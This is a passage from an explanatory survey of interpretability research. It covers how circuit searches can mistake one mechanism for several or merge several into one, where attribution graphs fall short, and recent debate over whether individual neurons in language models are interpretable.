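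The circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare tokens were larger. This looks like evidence that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms, but three further tests gave no reliable sign of that:

- Connections that ACDC had found for only one band also improved performance on the others.
- In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
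- Internal values from one band worked in place of those from another.

Repeated searches within a single band also returned different circuits that did the same job. Makou and colleagues suggest that ACDC picks one of many equally good circuits, and that small differences in the input affect which one it picks. They call the false appearance of separate mechanisms "phantom specialization". A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

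Finding no difference means little if the tests could not have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one for copying from the prompt and one for answering from memory. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components, and the procedure detected the difference. In the Pythia models, it could still have missed effects smaller than roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. It also did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or among features within a component.

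A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections are kept during testing. Suppose a search selects two of the 50 connections that leave an attention head. Many studies would count the whole head as part of the circuit and keep all 50 when testing the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this practice inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Part of a small circuit's apparent success may therefore come from connections the search rejected.

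### One circuit from several mechanisms

A search can also make the opposite mistake and return a single circuit for two mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao created this situation deliberately. One of their tasks was addition, such as 10 + 50. Another was to remember which object was in which box. After reading that box D held a key and box C a rose, for example, the model had to name the object in box D. They searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using each task alone and then an equal mixture of the two, and kept the top 5% of connections each time. The table shows how faithful each circuit was to the full model:

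| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its connections, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is mostly the two circuits joined together, which its high faithfulness doesn't show.

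Rai, Geva and Yao then asked whether the same thing could happen within one task. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks to make 32 variants, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. For the box task in Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts, but only 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth object.

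The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Success in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. The median share of connections in common was 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both, so shared connections are little help in interpreting these results. This supports the warning by Makou and colleagues against inferring a mechanism from a circuit's structure alone.

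As a remedy, Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They estimate how much each connection matters for each prompt, compress these estimates into 20 numbers per prompt, and group prompts with similar numbers. They then extract one circuit per group.

When the researchers mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants with the clearest differences, 87% to 100% of prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. For the other pairs, the circuits did not consistently show a clearer division than circuits from random groups. The researchers also specified the number of groups in these tests, but they would not know that number for an ordinary set of prompts.

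Mixed circuits could be a particular problem for two-step questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that a model may answer some of these questions by first computing the intermediate value and others directly. A circuit search over all the questions could return one circuit that contains both methods, and a researcher could mistake the two alternatives for successive steps.

### What an attribution graph covers

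An attribution graph does not average over prompts, so it avoids this kind of mixture. But Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of their prompts, and the cases they describe in detail come from that quarter. The graphs for Dallas, addition and the rhyming couplet may therefore be tidier than usual.

Even in a successful graph, the explanation stops wherever an important arrow comes from an error node. The errors also make long paths less reliable, because the replacement model holds each error at its value for the original prompt. If a researcher weakens the Texas features in the replacement model, the later errors stay the same, whereas Claude would recompute everything that depends on those features. An indirect effect that passes through several features may therefore exist in the replacement model but not in Claude, which is why the explanation relies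 so heavily on interventions on Claude itself.

Self-repair can't appear in these graphs. An arrow's weight depends on the activity of its source, so a backup feature that is inactive on the prompt has arrows of weight zero. Even a graph that includes everything that contributed to "Austin" doesn't show what the model would do if one contribution were removed.

The graphs are also too large to describe without simplifying. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is a summary that groups features under shared labels, and features with the same label may differ in ways that matter for another question.

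### Neurons or learned features

Error nodes arise because learned features only approximate the network. Neurons are part of the network itself, so circuits made of neurons need no error nodes. Researchers turned away from neurons partly because many of them respond to inputs unrelated to each other, and because the circuits seemed to need too many neurons.

Arora and colleagues dispute the second reason. They looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and features from a sparse autoencoder did no better at that size. (The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two.)

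Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' values together. Circuits built from those mixed values needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from each neuron's own activity. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activity and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect.

They also point out that learned features can split one concept into several, and that following a model through training would require extra computation to learn new features. Like attribution graphs, their method holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain those patterns.

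Cammarata disputes the first reason in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the AI company Goodfire published in October 2026. He had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. A famous example was an image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

He also proposes that neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

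In a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3 32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what qualifies as a single job.

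In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI classed only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The newsletter thezvi objects that the two percentages are not directly comparable. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. He now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

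Other researchers were less impressed than some of the public. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a single meaning. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

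Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because a researcher can say what most neurons respond to without being able to explain most of what the network does with them.

### Tests of single neurons and small groups

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, studies Qwen3.6 35B, a model that sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, known as experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss on ordinary text by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced what activates each neuron and what later neurons do with its output. Most neurons had one kind of use, or one that far outweighed the others.

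AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activity could have undone.

The first result is useful here because it comes from removing many activations together, and adding up the results of separate tests could not replace that. But a small rise in average loss can hide a large drop in some abilities, such as answering two-step questions, which Claude failed to do when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space. The weak activations might likewise matter most when the model has to combine several things.

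Shone and Dunlap also studied neurons in November, as part of a research programme at Anthropic, but focused on what neurons add to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When the researchers moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They also found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact mostly represent concepts related to it.

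One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the name "John" more likely in the output for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs have little in common, but its effect on the output is easy to describe.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that work together, without specifying their function beforehand. It tests each group by ablating it and, separately, by keeping it while ablating the other MLP neurons in the same layers. In one case, six neurons and four others that are always active preserved most of the prediction when the rest of the MLP neurons in six layers were ablated. The median KL divergence between the original and resulting output probabilities was only 0.053.

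Unlike removing neurons one at a time, testing a whole group accounts for backups within it, meaning neurons that take over when others are removed. But the model's behaviour on many prompts is still unexplained. The search may have missed some groups, and some computations may be spread over too many neurons to form a small group.

### From legible neurons to their combinations

Cammarata expects each neuron that researchers explain to make its neighbours easier to explain. In extracts that thezvi reprints, he compares this to a crossword. If a researcher knows what activates a neuron and what its output does, only a few descriptions of the neuron itself will fit. He also expects larger models to be easier to understand in one respect, because their neurons are more specialised. He suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls this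 highly speculative.

The crossword argument is strongest for direct links between neurons, since anyone with the model's weights can calculate how strongly one neuron's output affects another's input. It is weaker when the effect of one input depends on another. This can happen even within a single neuron. In many current models, a neuron's activity is the product of a gate and a signal:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}},$$

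where $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the residual stream. Suppose one earlier component raises $g$ from 0 to 3 and another raises $u$ from 0 to 2. The neuron's activity is then about 5.7. Without either component it is 0, and without both it is also 0. Each removal costs 5.7, and so does the double removal, so the interaction is −5.7. A description such as "active for Texas in questions about capitals" may express the combination, but a separate label for each input would not.

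Cammarata's account of neurons allows for this. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he describes them as a form of control flow, in which a neuron often acts as a gate for a region of the network. A researcher describing a gate has to know what passes through it and when, so the description includes part of how circuits combine.

Even a reliable list of neuron labels would leave many combinations to check. Hindustan Times gives Nanda's example, in which a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could together form part of a plan to take over the world. The example is fanciful, but the objection is serious because neither label would indicate what the pair does. The same neuron's output can also reach different later circuits depending on where the attention heads attend. Legible neurons would make these combinations easier to investigate, but researchers would still have to test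 them.

### Predicting a combination in advance

A stricter test of an account of the parts is whether it predicts what the model does when a new task combines them. Suppose researchers have traced how a model recalls the Earth's tilt and, separately, how it simplifies recipes for a child. Before asking the model to explain the seasons to a child, they would write down what the answer should contain and where it is likely to go wrong. They would also predict how much worse the answer would get with each circuit disabled alone and with both disabled together, because the combined effect depends on how the circuits interact. Their predictions should be more accurate than another language model's guesses from the prompt.

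Some experiments have tested part of the question of whether the parts add up to the whole. In Llama 3.1 8B, Rai, Geva and Yao found that a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two did not work for sums of three. The circuit for two numbers evidently lacks something that the longer sum needs, even though adding a third number might seem to require only using the same circuit again. They had not set out to predict this result, so it is more a reason for caution about such predictions than a test of one.

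Zhang and colleagues came closer with their small transformer trained on invented facts. Their explanation of why the model failed on some chains of facts suggested passing the input through the same layers twice. With this change, the model succeeded even on most chains of two facts that it had seen only separately. This was a successful prediction about combinations, but the model was small enough for the researchers to control everything it had learned.

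Separate accounts of the parts would have given wrong predictions in at least two of the earlier cases involving larger models. No one working from those accounts would have expected Claude to answer 98 instead of 88 after the researchers suppressed an addition feature, or Llama 2 to change its answer about flights to Hawaii when its estimate of the user changed.
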